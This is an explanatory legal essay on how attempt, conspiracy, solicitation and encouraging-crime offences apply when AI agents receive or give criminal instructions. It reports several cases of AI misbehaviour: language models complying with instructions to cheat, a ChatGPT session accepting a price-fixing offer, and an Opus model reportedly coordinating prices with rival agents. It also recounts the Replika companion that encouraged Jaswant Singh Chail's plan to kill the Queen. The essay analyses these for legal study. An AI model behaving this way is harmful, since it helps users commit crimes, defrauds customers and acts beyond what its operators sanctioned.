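# Attempt, conspiracy and solicitation when AI agents are involved in crime

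## What do attempt, conspiracy and solicitation require?

Attempt, conspiracy and solicitation are the main inchoate offences, which are offences of moving toward a crime. A person can be guilty of one even if the crime itself never happens. A person attempts a crime by going far enough toward committing it, with the intent to do so. People conspire when they agree to commit a crime, though some laws also require an act toward it. A person solicits a crime by asking, ordering or encouraging someone else to commit it, which older English law called incitement.

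Courts came to treat attempt as a general crime only in the nineteenth century, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt* (2025). Modern American law owes much to the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 and that many states follow in part. The Code groups the three offences together under common rules. At the federal level, Congress has never passed a general attempt statute and instead adds attempt to particular crimes. In England and Wales, separate Acts of Parliament cover conspiracy (1977), attempt (1981) and encouraging or assisting crime (2007), which replaced incitement. All these laws were developed for people dealing with other people. AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by acting through software, messages or payments) put in doubt the assumptions that there is another person, a real agreement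 and a guilty mind.

### Why the law punishes unfinished crimes

The law punishes attempt, conspiracy and solicitation partly for a practical reason. If it covered only finished crimes, police who learned of a planned killing would have no grounds to step in before anyone died.

Luck can decide whether an attempt succeeds. Suppose two gunmen fire at their enemies and one misses because the target bends down to tie a shoe. He made the same choice as the gunman who hit, so it is hard to call him less blameworthy. Hawaii, whose penal code follows the Model Penal Code closely, applies this reasoning to sentencing. Except for attempted murder, an attempt there generally carries the same grade as the completed crime. According to the official commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Inchoate Crimes* chapter, this is because the court should respond to the offender's dangerous disposition, which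 is the same whether or not the attempt succeeds.

Legal theorists disagree about what in an attempt deserves punishment. In *Criminal Attempts*, Gideon Yaffe (2014) divides them into subjectivists, who locate the wrong in the defendant's state of mind, and objectivists, who locate it in the conduct. Subjectivists then have to explain why they are not punishing thoughts, while objectivists have to explain what is wrong with conduct that hurt nobody. Yaffe's own answer is the "Transfer Principle", which holds that if the state may criminalize some conduct, it may also criminalize trying to engage in it. Similarly, a father who forbids his daughter to jump on the sofa has implicitly forbidden her to try.

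The principle fits attempt well but fits conspiracy and solicitation less well, since people can agree to a robbery, or ask for one, without yet trying to rob anybody. The Hawaii commentary gives a separate reason for punishing conspiracy, the special dangers of criminals acting in groups. It concedes that there is an argument for not punishing solicitation at all, because any crime still depends on the independent will of the person asked. Hawaii generally grades solicitation one step below the crime solicited.

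### Levels of mens rea

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, or mens rea, as well as a guilty act. The Model Penal Code has four levels, and a fire in an apartment building can illustrate them all:

- **Purpose:** the arsonist sets the fire in order to kill a tenant.
- **Knowledge:** the arsonist wants only the insurance money but is practically certain that tenants will die.
- **Recklessness:** the arsonist realizes that someone may be inside and goes ahead anyway.
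- **Negligence:** a careless smoker starts the fire without thinking of the danger, though a reasonable person would have seen it.

"Intent" is a looser word. It always includes purpose, and in some statutes it includes knowledge as well.

### Attempt

Attempt requires an intent to commit the crime and an act that goes far enough toward it. Courts have found the act much harder to define than the intent. Under the Model Penal Code, the act must be a "substantial step" in a course of conduct the defendant plans to end in the crime, and it must strongly corroborate the defendant's criminal purpose. The Hawaii commentary lists conduct that can qualify, including lying in wait for the victim, scouting the scene, possessing tools that have no lawful use in the circumstances, and soliciting an innocent person to carry out an element of the crime. Jurors are to focus on what the defendant has already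 done rather than on what remained to be done.

CALI's *Inchoate Offenses*, a casebook chapter, reprints a case that shows how early conduct can count as an attempt. In *United States v. Mandujano* (1974), a man took $650 from an undercover officer for an ounce of heroin, left to find a supplier, and came back an hour later with the money but no heroin. Although he never delivered any drugs, the appeals court upheld his conviction for attempted distribution and his fifteen-year sentence, because the jury could treat asking for and taking the money as a substantial step.

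The English test, in section 1 of the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, is whether the defendant has done an act "more than merely preparatory" to the offence. Judging by this wording, an attempt probably begins later than under the American "substantial step" test. A burglar who walks around a house photographing the locks may have taken a substantial step, but in ordinary English the burglar is still preparing. However, the section gives no examples, so the result depends heavily on the facts of each case.

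Attempts often have no chance of success because, for example, the gun is empty or the supposed victim is already dead. This is no defence under the English Act or the Model Penal Code, because both require courts to judge defendants on the facts as they believed them to be. Someone who offers a bribe to a supposed juror is guilty of attempting to bribe a juror even if the recipient is not one. In *United States v. Crow*, which Yaffe discusses, a man pressed "StephieFL", apparently a thirteen-year-old girl, for explicit photographs. The court rejected his appeal even though StephieFL was an adult police officer. But a defendant cannot be guilty of attempting a crime that does not exist. A witness who tries to give false but immaterial testimony does not attempt perjury, even if the witness believes all false testimony is perjury, because the offence covers only material falsehoods. US federal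 courts have sometimes left open a defence of "legal impossibility", but defendants rarely succeed with it.

Jurisdictions differ on whether abandoning the crime is a defence to attempt. A person who gives up before taking a substantial step has not committed an attempt. After that step, the Model Penal Code offers a defence to someone who gives up the crime voluntarily and completely, but not to someone who postpones it or stops because success now looks less likely. Federal courts recognize no such defence, and section 1 of the English Act contains none. Yaffe argues against the defence because a defendant who abandons the crime has still tried to commit it, though abandonment may justify a lighter sentence.

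### Conspiracy

The central act in conspiracy is the agreement. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code sec. 5.03* covers a person who, with the purpose of promoting or facilitating a crime, agrees with another that one of them will commit it, or agrees to help plan or commit it. Section 1 of the English *Criminal Law Act 1977* requires an agreement on a course of conduct that, if carried out as the parties intend, will necessarily involve an offence by at least one of them. As with attempt, the agreement is still a conspiracy if facts unknown to the parties make the offence impossible.

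Punishing an agreement comes close to punishing thought and speech alone, as the legal scholar Sacharoff observes. Courts reply that agreeing is itself an act and shows that the conspirators are serious. Many American laws also require an overt act. In Hawaii, one of the conspirators must commit such an act, as a sign of settled intention, but any act in pursuance of the plan is enough, even one well short of a substantial step. Only some federal conspiracy offences have this requirement. English law does not require an overt act, so the offence is complete once the parties agree.

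The agreement need not be explicit, but under the Hawaii code a person must enter it with the purpose of promoting the crime. A landlord who rents out a house knowing the tenant will run a gambling den there does not conspire with the tenant unless the landlord also wants to promote the gambling.

Jurisdictions differ on whether a defendant can conspire with someone who only pretends to agree. Under the bilateral rule, at least two people must truly agree. The Ninth Circuit's *Conspiracy—Sears Charge*, a model instruction for federal juries, applies that rule: there is no conspiracy if the defendant's only partner was a government agent who secretly intended to frustrate the plan. Under the unilateral rule, the defendant need only believe they have agreed with another person, even if that person is pretending. The Model Penal Code takes this approach, and Hawaii follows it. Washington's statute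 was modelled on the code, but in *State v. Pacheco* (1994) the state's supreme court held that it still required a genuine agreement. The defendant's only partner in the supposed murder plot in that case was an undercover agent.

A treatise section on the "plurality" requirement gives the case for each rule. The bilateral rule can force an undercover officer to delay an arrest until the suspect has gone far enough to commit attempt, even though the suspect is no less dangerous because the partner was a fake. But if conspiracy law exists because groups are dangerous, the bilateral rule fits better, since one plotter and one police officer are not a group. The choice again depends on the rationale for conspiracy law, with lawmakers favouring the unilateral rule if they worry about dangerous people and the bilateral rule if they worry about dangerous combinations.

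Under section 2 of the 1977 Act, there is no conspiracy in English law if the only other party is, throughout the agreement, a child under the age of criminal responsibility, the intended victim, or the defendant's spouse or civil partner. In Hawaii, by contrast, it is no defence that the partner was not legally responsible, did not understand that the plan was criminal, or lacked the state of mind required for the crime.

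### Solicitation, and the English offences that replaced incitement

Before the Model Penal Code, most American states punished solicitation of particular crimes, such as murder and prostitution, but had no statute covering solicitation in general, according to the treatise section *General Principles*. The code's general provision, Section 5.02, applies to a person who, with the purpose of promoting or facilitating a crime, "commands, encourages or requests another person to engage in specific conduct" that would amount to the crime, an attempt at it, or complicity in it.

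Solicitation is complete as soon as the solicitor makes the request. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #18* (2018) explains that the solicitor is guilty even if the other person refuses, or agrees while working for the police. Under the code, even a letter that never arrives can suffice. The request must be for concrete criminal conduct, partly to protect free speech, so general praise of revolution is not enough. The commission's draft also follows the prevailing American view in requiring purpose. Under that rule, a car dealer who talks a customer into buying a car, knowing that the customer will use it in a bank robbery, does not solicit robbery unless the dealer wants the robbery to happen.

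The commission uses an example from the treatise writer Wayne LaFave to show how the offences relate. A asks C to kill B. If C refuses at once, A is guilty of solicitation and C is not guilty of anything. If C agrees, both are guilty of conspiracy. If C tries and fails, both are guilty of attempted murder, and if C succeeds, both are guilty of murder.

In practice, solicitation and attempt can overlap. Ronald Decker paid $5,000 to an undercover officer, whom he believed to be a hitman, to kill his sister. A California court held that this was attempted murder as well as solicitation, which raised the possible sentence from nine years to life. Yaffe would reach the same result by treating solicitation as an attempt when the defendant wants the other person to bring about the result that defines the crime, such as a death, but not when the defendant wants them to perform an act that the crime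 requires.

England has gone further than the American codes. The common law of incitement covered people who encouraged a crime that never took place, but people who merely assisted such a crime escaped. Someone who lent a van for a burglary was guilty of nothing if the burglar then stayed at home. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, called this distinction a "major defect", as the High Court of Justice's *Omar Scott v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022) recalls. Part 2 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* (2007) abolished incitement and put three offences in its place, each of which covers both encouragement and assistance:

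- **Section 44** applies to a person who does an act capable of encouraging or assisting an offence and intends to encourage or assist it. Foreseeing that effect is not by itself intent.
- **Section 45** needs no such intent. The person must believe that the offence will happen and that their act will encourage or assist it.
- **Section 46** covers a person who believes that one or more of several offences will happen without knowing which, such as a driver who takes a gang to a house expecting either a robbery or a beating.

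A person can be guilty under any of them even if no offence follows. The American car dealer could therefore be guilty in England under section 45, unless the dealer proved the section 50 defence of acting reasonably. In *Scott* the defendant had exchanged calls and texts with a prisoner who kept an illegal phone in his cell. The court held that section 45 can apply to a crime already under way, because encouraging someone to continue an offence is enough.

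The wording also differs from the Model Penal Code's. Sections 44 to 46 refer to encouraging or assisting "an offence" and do not contain the words "another person". Where the offence requires fault, section 47 allows the prosecution to prove that the defendant believed that whoever did the act would have the necessary guilty mind, or was reckless about that. Alternatively, the prosecution can prove that the defendant's own state of mind would have met the fault requirement if the defendant had done the act.

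### Complicity and the innocent agent

Complicity is liability for helping or encouraging a crime that another person commits or attempts. It is a way of being guilty of that person's crime and not a separate offence, so the prosecution has to prove that the crime, or an attempt at it, took place. This is the main difference from the offences above. Hawaii narrows this difference by treating an unsuccessful effort to help as an attempt. If A learns that B plans to kill C and stops a warning from reaching C, A is guilty of attempted murder even if B never acts on the plan.

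An innocent agent is someone used to carry out a crime who is not guilty of it, for example because they do not know what they are doing. A courier who delivers a parcel bomb, believing that it contains books, is an innocent agent, and the sender is guilty of the killing as if the sender had delivered the bomb in person. If the courier turns the job down, American codes on the Hawaii model still allow the sender to be convicted of solicitation, since the courier's ignorance is no defence, and the request may also count as a substantial step toward murder.

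### Intent, even where the completed crime needs less

Many crimes require only recklessness or negligence, but attempting them usually requires intent. Manslaughter is the standard example. A driver who races down a crowded street and kills a pedestrian may be guilty of manslaughter through recklessness, and some legal systems also punish negligent killing. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, the driver is not guilty of attempted manslaughter, because he was not trying to kill anyone.

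The Hawaii Supreme Court applied this reasoning in 1995, when it held that attempted reckless manslaughter is not an offence. It did allow attempted manslaughter where the defendant means to kill but extreme emotional disturbance reduces the crime from murder to manslaughter.

The purpose requirement has exceptions. Under the Model Penal Code and the Hawaii statute, knowledge can be enough when the crime involves a result. An arsonist who is practically certain that the tenants will die can be guilty of attempting to murder them. Recklessness can also be enough for a surrounding circumstance. Suppose killing a police officer is a special crime that requires only recklessness about the victim's job. A person who tries to kill an officer while recklessly taking the officer for a security guard has attempted that crime. The defendant must still intend the death or foresee it as practically certain.

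Conspiracy has an even stricter intent requirement than attempt. Under the Model Penal Code, two people who agree to blow up a building, knowing that the people inside will die, conspire only to destroy the building, because killing is not their purpose. Once they take a substantial step with the bomb, both can be guilty of attempted murder. People cannot conspire to kill by negligence, for the same reason that they cannot attempt to.

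A legislature can still punish a near miss by making the risky conduct itself a crime, as with reckless driving or reckless endangerment. Without such a law, a reckless or negligent act that hurts nobody may not be a crime.

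## What is a person guilty of who tells an AI agent to commit a crime?

Suppose Ray has the stolen password to a stranger's bank account. He gives it to an AI agent and tells the agent to move all the money to his own account. If the agent succeeds, Ray is guilty of theft. If it starts the transfer but the bank blocks it, he is very probably guilty of attempted theft. The hardest case is if the agent refuses, because Ray has asked for a crime but has not asked another person to commit it.

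### If the agent succeeds

Ray cannot escape liability by pointing out that software made the transfer. One way to hold him liable is to treat the AI as an innocent agent, like a courier who unknowingly delivers a parcel bomb. Several writers on autonomous weapons take this view. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court seems to allow this approach, since it covers a person who commits a crime "through another person", whether or not that person is criminally responsible.

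Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, objects that an AI system is not a person: "It is not being used 'like an instrument'; it is an instrument." On this view, the user commits the crime directly, much like someone who pulls a trigger. Coco's example is a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the data of an enemy's targeting system so that it strikes hospitals.

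Coco thinks the distinction matters little because the human is a perpetrator either way. That is true of completed crimes, but the distinction matters more when the crime fails. If the agent is only a tool, asking it to steal is hard to describe as solicitation, but it can still be a step in Ray's own attempt to steal.

Complicity does not apply here, because it requires a crime by someone else. Coco notes that a human cannot aid and abet a crime if a fully autonomous machine carried out all the conduct, because there is then no crime to assist. But the prosecution does not need to treat Ray as an accomplice, because he committed the theft himself.

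### If the bank blocks the transfer

By the time the bank steps in, Ray has chosen a victim, supplied the password and started the theft. This is a substantial step under the Model Penal Code and probably "more than merely preparatory" under the English test. An empty account would not give Ray a defence under either law.

The Code's abandonment defence might help Ray if he stopped the agent himself before the money moved, but not if he did so because a fraud alert appeared on his screen. The agent's refusal would not help him, because it does not show that he changed his mind.

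### If the agent refuses: attempt

If the agent refuses, Ray has attempted theft only if typing the instruction was more than mere preparation. Section 5.01(2)(g) of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) lists "soliciting an innocent agent to engage in conduct constituting an element of the crime" among the kinds of conduct that can be a substantial step toward a crime. If such conduct strongly corroborates the defendant's criminal purpose, a judge cannot rule it insufficient as a matter of law and must leave the question to the jury.

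It is unclear whether software counts as an "innocent agent". The drafters probably had people in mind, though this paragraph does not use the word "person". But the prosecution does not need to win that argument, because the list is not exhaustive. If the AI is merely an instrument, Ray's instruction looks more like starting a machine than making a request to a courier.

The Code has another rule for crimes defined by a result, such as murder. A person attempts such a crime by doing something in the belief that it will cause the result "without further conduct on his part". If Ray ordered an armed drone to kill someone, expecting it to obey, the order alone could be attempted murder even if the drone's software rejected it. Theft is usually defined by the taking of property, so a court is more likely to apply the substantial-step test in the bank case.

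The answer then depends largely on what Ray still had to do. If he had supplied the password and the agent needed no further approval, his instruction resembles pulling the trigger of a gun that jams. If the agent was only drawing up a plan for him to approve, he looks more like someone preparing a theft. The case is harder if he told the agent to "find someone rich and empty their account", because he has nothing left to do but the agent still has to find a victim and break into an account. The American test depends mainly on what the defendant has already done, which favours the prosecution. An English court could more easily decide that the theft had not yet begun.

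The prosecution must also prove that Ray intended the theft to happen. A security researcher who sends the same instruction to check that the agent refuses has no such intent.

### If the agent refuses: solicitation

Solicitation under section 5.02 of the Model Penal Code covers only requests to "another person". The Code's general definition of "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, so an AI agent does not qualify. If the request had been made to a human, solicitation would be the obvious charge, even if the human refused.

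Prosecutors might turn to section 5.04, under which it does not matter that the person solicited "is irresponsible or has an immunity to prosecution". Ray could therefore be guilty of soliciting someone with a severe mental illness, even if that person could never be convicted of the theft. New York's rule goes further. Under the New York State Senate's *Criminal solicitation; no defense*, it is no defence that the person solicited did not know the conduct was criminal or could not form the required mental state.

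These provisions support the prosecution's policy argument because they focus on the danger the solicitor poses, and Ray is no less dangerous for having asked a machine. But the prosecution must still prove that there was another person, even if it need not prove that this person was responsible. A court would have to stretch the words to convict Ray, which courts are generally reluctant to do in criminal cases.

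Other wording could lead to a different result. Montana's statute refers to a person who "commands, encourages, or facilitates" the commission of an offence, without mentioning another person. According to Lexplug's *State v. Bush*, a summary of a 1981 decision, Montana's supreme court relied on the word "facilitates" to hold that using an unwitting innocent agent was solicitation. That agent was human, but the wording could more easily cover a machine. In the District of Columbia, by contrast, Ray would not be guilty of the general solicitation offence even if he had asked a human, because it covers only murder and other crimes of violence, as the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission explains.

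Suppose Ray thinks he is messaging a human hacker but is actually messaging an AI agent. He has done everything he could to solicit a person. Under the Code, a failure to communicate doesn't matter if his conduct was "designed to effect such communication". A prosecutor could also charge him with attempting to solicit, because he would have committed solicitation if the facts had been as he believed. The commission treats similar mistakes as no defence. For example, a person can be guilty of soliciting someone who, unknown to them, is in a coma. Oddly, this makes Ray easier to convict of a solicitation offence if he mistakes the AI agent for a person than if he knows what it is.

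### Encouraging or assisting a crime in England

English law may handle the refusal more easily. The natural charge is under section 44 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, which could apply if Ray's instruction was capable of encouraging or assisting theft.

Theft requires dishonesty, which an AI agent presumably lacks in the legal sense. Section 47(5) provides three ways around this. Two depend on Ray's belief or recklessness about the agent's fault, and may fail if he thinks of the agent as mere software. The third depends on Ray's own state of mind, and is satisfied if he would have been acting dishonestly had he made the transfer himself. Under section 47(6), the court must assume that he could have made it, even if he lacked the technical skill.

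The official explanatory notes to the *Serious Crime Act 2007* illustrate this with a woman who encourages a man to have sex with someone she believes does not consent. The man reasonably believes the victim does consent, so he lacks the fault required for rape. The woman can still be guilty of encouraging rape because her own state of mind meets the fault requirement, even though English law defines rape in a way that prevents her from physically committing it herself.

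The man in this example is a person, so the example does not settle whether the "act" Ray encourages could be a machine's. The wording of section 47 helps the prosecution because it refers to "the doing of an act which would amount to the commission of that offence" without specifying who does the act. However, the explanatory notes paraphrase the test as what would happen "were another person to do the act". The notes are not part of the law, but courts can use them to interpret it. The defence could also argue that only a person can commit theft, so a transfer by software would not amount to theft by the software, whatever Ray was thinking.

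The prosecution could reply that under the third route the court already has to imagine Ray doing the act, and Ray is a person. The defence would answer that the court imagines this only to decide fault. Both readings are plausible, but the English wording leaves more room for a conviction than "another person" does in the American Code.

If the agent's developer has trained it so well that it would never help with theft, Ray's instruction may not be "capable" of encouraging or assisting anything. Prosecutors could then charge him with attempting the section 44 offence, on the basis that he believed the agent would obey.

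If Ray is convicted under section 44, he faces the same maximum sentence as for theft itself. Hawaii, by contrast, generally gives a one-step reduction for solicitation.

### How likely is the agent to refuse?

The old argument for treating solicitation leniently, that the person asked may refuse, is weaker if AI agents usually do as their users ask.

Köbis, Rahwan, Rilla and colleagues tested such obedience in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In one task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine by writing explicit rules, and 12–16% were when they only had to set a general goal, somewhere between maximizing accuracy and maximizing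 profit.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents or for large language models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. When the instructions called for full cheating, fewer than half of the human agents complied, while the models usually did. Guardrails reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Explicit bans on cheating in the particular task were the most effective.

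The experiments weaken the argument for leniency, but they do not show how often an agent would empty a bank account. Misreporting a die roll for a small payment is far less serious than theft, so a model that would do it may still refuse to use a stolen password. Developers have also since replaced all four models.

The goal-setting result also suggests that a user's guilt may be hard to prove. A user who tells an agent to "maximize profit" may hope that it will cheat but never ask it to. That instruction may be too vague to count as solicitation or to prove a criminal purpose. Ray's instruction is explicit, so he would be easier to convict than many of the people in these experiments.

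### Can Ray conspire with the agent?

Suppose the agent replies, "I agree. I'll transfer the money tonight." Under the bilateral rule, this is not a conspiracy, because Ray is the only person involved.

The unilateral rule looks more promising for the prosecution, since it depends on what Ray believes. If he thinks the agent is a human hacker, he can be guilty of conspiracy even though he was alone. He is not guilty under this rule if he knows the agent is software, because he then does not believe that he is agreeing with another person.

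Section 5.04 applies to conspiracy as well as solicitation, but it is again written for cases where the other party is a person. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's commentary, that party's legal status is not a concern because the danger of joint action "remains essentially the same" whether or not one conspirator can be successfully prosecuted. A capable agent arguably creates some of the same danger, because it lets one person do the work of several. This may be a good reason to change the law, but the present wording does not cover AI agents.

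English law is less flexible. An agreement with only a nine-year-old is not a conspiracy, so it would be strange if an agreement with only an AI agent were one. Ray's belief that the agent was human would probably not help the prosecution, because there would still be no agreement between two people, and English law does not recognize an attempt to conspire.

### Can a pricing model conspire with a rival's manager?

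The strongest case for treating an AI system as a conspirator comes from antitrust law. In *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under U.S. Antitrust Laws?*, Asil and Wollmann imagine two competing firms. Firm A's manager hands pricing over to a language model that can also send emails. Perhaps without the manager's knowledge, the model emails firm B's manager and offers to raise A's prices by 20% if B does the same. B's manager agrees.

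If two human managers had done this, it would have been a crime under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. The law punishes the agreement itself, and the firms cannot defend it by arguing the prices were reasonable. Asil and Wollmann argue that the model can supply both the agreement and the criminal intent on firm A's side.

To show that this could happen, they tested ChatGPT-3.5 in July 2023. They told it to act as "PricingGPT" and maximize a company's profits in a market with two firms. When they asked it to name one strategy, it chose the "Collusive Pricing Strategy". They then posed as a competitor's manager, told it that both firms would benefit from a 20% price increase, and asked for a yes or no answer. It replied, "I accept the proposal to increase prices by 20%."

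These replies came from single sessions, and other sessions produced different ones. In one, the model replied that it had no authority to accept or reject offers. In another, it recommended negotiating a strategy that would not violate antitrust law. The prompts also made collusion the obvious answer, and the model was not setting real prices. The test shows that a model could produce words of agreement, but not how often a deployed pricing system would do so.

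#### Capacity to agree

Asil and Wollmann give four arguments that courts could treat the model as capable of agreeing:

- **Substance over form:** antitrust courts look at the result of an arrangement and do not require a formal agreement. Price-fixing harms customers in the same way whether a person or a machine arranges it.
- **Public policy:** if a machine could not agree, firms could use one to fix prices and keep the profits without breaking the law.
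- **The Turing test:** Alan Turing argued that we should judge whether machines think by how they behave, as we do with other people. Courts could likewise infer an agreement from an offer, an acceptance and the power to change prices.
- **Contract law:** the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted, recognizes contracts made by "electronic agents", even if no human reviewed the terms.

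The first two arguments show why a gap in the law would be harmful, but that does not by itself justify a criminal conviction. The Turing argument is more direct, but it works only if agreement is just a matter of outward behaviour. That is closer to the truth in contract law than in conspiracy law, where a police officer who pretends to agree does not count as agreeing under the bilateral rule.

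The contract argument may instead show that the agreement is between firm A and firm B. The drafters of the electronic transactions law called the electronic agent a "tool" of the person using it, and said the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. If the pricing model is also a tool, there is no need to treat it as a conspirator, but it is then difficult to find a guilty mind at firm A.

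#### Capacity for intent

The other three arguments address this difficulty. First, section 1 does not require a specific intent to cause harm. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels*, an appeals court upheld a company's conviction even though a jury had acquitted the employee involved. Second, some courts have combined what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), one employee knew about a duty to report large cash transactions and another knew about the transactions. The bank was guilty even though neither employee alone knew enough to be guilty. Third, the law holds psychopaths responsible even though they do not internalize moral rules. ChatGPT could likewise describe collusion as illegal and unethical and still choose it.

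None of these fully closes the gap. The company cases still involved human acts and human knowledge, whereas perhaps nobody at firm A knows about the emails. Other courts have been less willing to combine employees' knowledge. Psychopaths may lack empathy, but they are people with beliefs and intentions, and the dispute is about whether a language model has anything similar.

Even if the arguments succeed, they depend on an unusually low standard of intent. In *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that knowing an action's probable consequences can be enough for a criminal antitrust conviction when the action has anticompetitive effects. A model that correctly predicts higher prices might appear to meet that standard. But ordinary conspiracy under the Model Penal Code requires a purpose to promote the crime, so predicting the result is not enough.

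The pricing case does not help much with the bank account case, because it involves two separate firms but perhaps no human at firm A who meant to collude. Ray has the necessary purpose but no other person to conspire with.

#### Who would be punished?

A court cannot imprison a language model or collect a fine from it. Asil and Wollmann therefore rely on respondeat superior, the rule that makes a company liable for what its employees or agents do within their authority and at least partly to benefit the company, even if they break company policy. A model used to set profitable prices seems to meet these conditions. Firm A could be fined up to $100 million or more, and B's manager could face up to ten years in prison. A's manager would also be liable if he had the required intent.

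But respondeat superior makes a company liable for a crime its agent committed, so the agent must first have committed one. If courts treat the model as a tool, they would have to find the offence in what firm A's people did or knew. Legislators could avoid the problem by making companies directly liable for price-fixing by their software.

More recent experiments suggest that the scenario is realistic. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues had language models act as sellers in simulated markets. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other, though the tendency varied between models. In February 2026, the AI testing company Andon Labs reported that it had told Claude Opus 4.6 to maximize its balance in a simulated vending-machine business, and that the model had persuaded competing AI agents to coordinate prices. If AI agents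 colluded with each other like this in a real market, prosecutors might not find any human who had agreed to anything.

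## Who is guilty when an AI system urges a person to commit a crime?

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had been exchanging messages for three weeks with "Sarai", an AI companion he had created on the app Replika, and some of its replies had encouraged him. A person who sent the same replies might well have been guilty of a crime, but because software sent them, Chail was probably the only guilty party.

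### R v Chail

Chail and the chatbot exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. When he asked whether it still loved him knowing he was an assassin, it replied, "Absolutely I do." When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise". Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, adds that when Chail wanted reassurance that he would succeed, the chatbot told him, "yes, you will."

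Hilliard (2023) notes in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* that the chatbot also told Chail it wanted to prevent his death and that his purpose was to live. Chail later told police that he gave himself up because he remembered those words, and the judge accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. The chatbot may therefore have helped to end the attack it had encouraged.

Chail pleaded guilty to attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign under the Treason Act 1842, having an offensive weapon, and making threats to kill. The judge sentenced him to nine years in custody and a further five years on licence. Chail was to stay in a high-security psychiatric hospital until he was well enough for prison.

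The judge did not find that the chatbot caused the crime, although Krook writes that the judge did. Chail had the idea of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. But one psychiatrist thought Chail was particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. Another, whom the prosecution had instructed, thought its supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions. The judge treated Chail's belief that he was talking to an angel through the app as a delusion, and reduced his sentence because of his mental disorder. He did not consider whether anyone at Replika was at fault.

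### If a person had sent the messages

Krook concludes that a human who sent Chail the chatbot's messages would probably have been guilty as an accomplice to his offence. English law requires very little encouragement for this. In the murder case *R v Giannetto* (1997), the Court of Appeal approved a trial judge's example of a husband who replies "oh goody" when another man says he is going to kill the husband's wife. That reply is enough to make the husband guilty of the murder. It would not matter that Chail already had a plan and a crossbow, because encouragement can count even if the crime would have happened without it.

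Intent would be harder to prove. Chail called himself a Sith, after the villains in *Star Wars*, and a sender who thought Chail was playing a game would not have intended to encourage a killing. The messages telling him to live would also help the defence. But if a jury decided that the sender intended to encourage the attack, it could convict even if Chail had stayed at home. The charge would then be encouraging an offence under section 44 of the Serious Crime Act or, in a state that follows the Model Penal Code, solicitation.

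None of these offences applies to the chatbot itself. Solicitation was a poor fit in the bank account case because the listener was not a person, and here the same problem applies to the speaker. A chatbot also seems to lack the necessary intent. Sheppard (2026) argues in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* that software has no stake in a user's crime and cannot want it to succeed, however helpful its answers look.

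### Why the developer is usually not guilty

A developer could be guilty if it built a chatbot to make people commit crimes. A terrorist group that trained a chatbot to urge its users to bomb a particular station would be soliciting the bombing through software, much as it could through a recorded message. Most developers have no such purpose. At worst, they know their product will sometimes encourage or help a criminal, and American courts have rarely treated that knowledge as enough for guilt.

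In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a leading example, Lauria ran a telephone answering service in California and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes who used it to take calls from clients. The court held that this knowledge did not make him a conspirator. He had no special stake in the prostitution; for example, he did not charge those customers more. Sheppard expects AI developers to rely on the same defence.

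However, *Lauria* involved prostitution, a minor offence, and the court suggested that knowledge alone might show intent when a supplier knows that its product will be used in a serious crime. Murder is serious enough, but prosecutors would have to prove that the supplier knew about the particular crime. Developers know that some users are violent, but usually no employee has read the conversation in which a user describes a plan.

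In Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, Geltzer and Habenicht compare two federal prosecutions of companies or executives whose services criminals used. In one, the chief executive and sales director of Backpage, a website known for prostitution ads, pleaded guilty, and three other officers were convicted at trial. Backpage employees had edited ads to remove explicit offers of sex for money and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators.

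FedEx, by contrast, was not convicted. Prosecutors charged it in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings from the authorities. They dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted that they could prove FedEx intended the drugs to be distributed illegally.

The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about whether social media companies had aided a terrorist attack. It held that liability requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and that providing a generic service which terrorists misuse is not enough.

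Geltzer and Habenicht draw three factors from the Backpage and FedEx cases: how detailed the help was, whether it mainly served criminals, and whether the company shaped its business around the crime. The last two favour a company like OpenAI, which offers the same chatbot to everyone and does not depend on crime for its income. The first seems less favourable, because a chatbot can tailor its advice to one user's plan far more closely than FedEx tailored its deliveries. But detailed help counted against Backpage because its employees gave it, which showed what they intended. A chatbot's detailed answer is much weaker evidence of what its developers intended.

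### Does the English "belief" offence reach developers?

Sections 45 and 46 of the Serious Crime Act pose a greater legal risk to developers because they require belief instead of purpose. A company with a hundred million users may be practically certain that its chatbot will encourage at least one of them to commit an assault. Read literally, section 45 might cover this, since the company believes both that an assault will happen and that its chatbot will encourage it.

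A court would probably resist that reading. Section 45 requires a belief that "the offence" will be committed, which suggests a more definite belief than a statistical prediction about unknown people. Otherwise, a company that sells millions of kitchen knives would be guilty of assisting the stabbings it knows will follow. Section 46 does not solve the problem, because it still requires the defendant to believe that at least one of the possible offences will happen.

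Even if section 45 applied, the company could try to prove the section 50 defence. The court would consider how serious the expected offence was and the company's purpose in releasing the chatbot.

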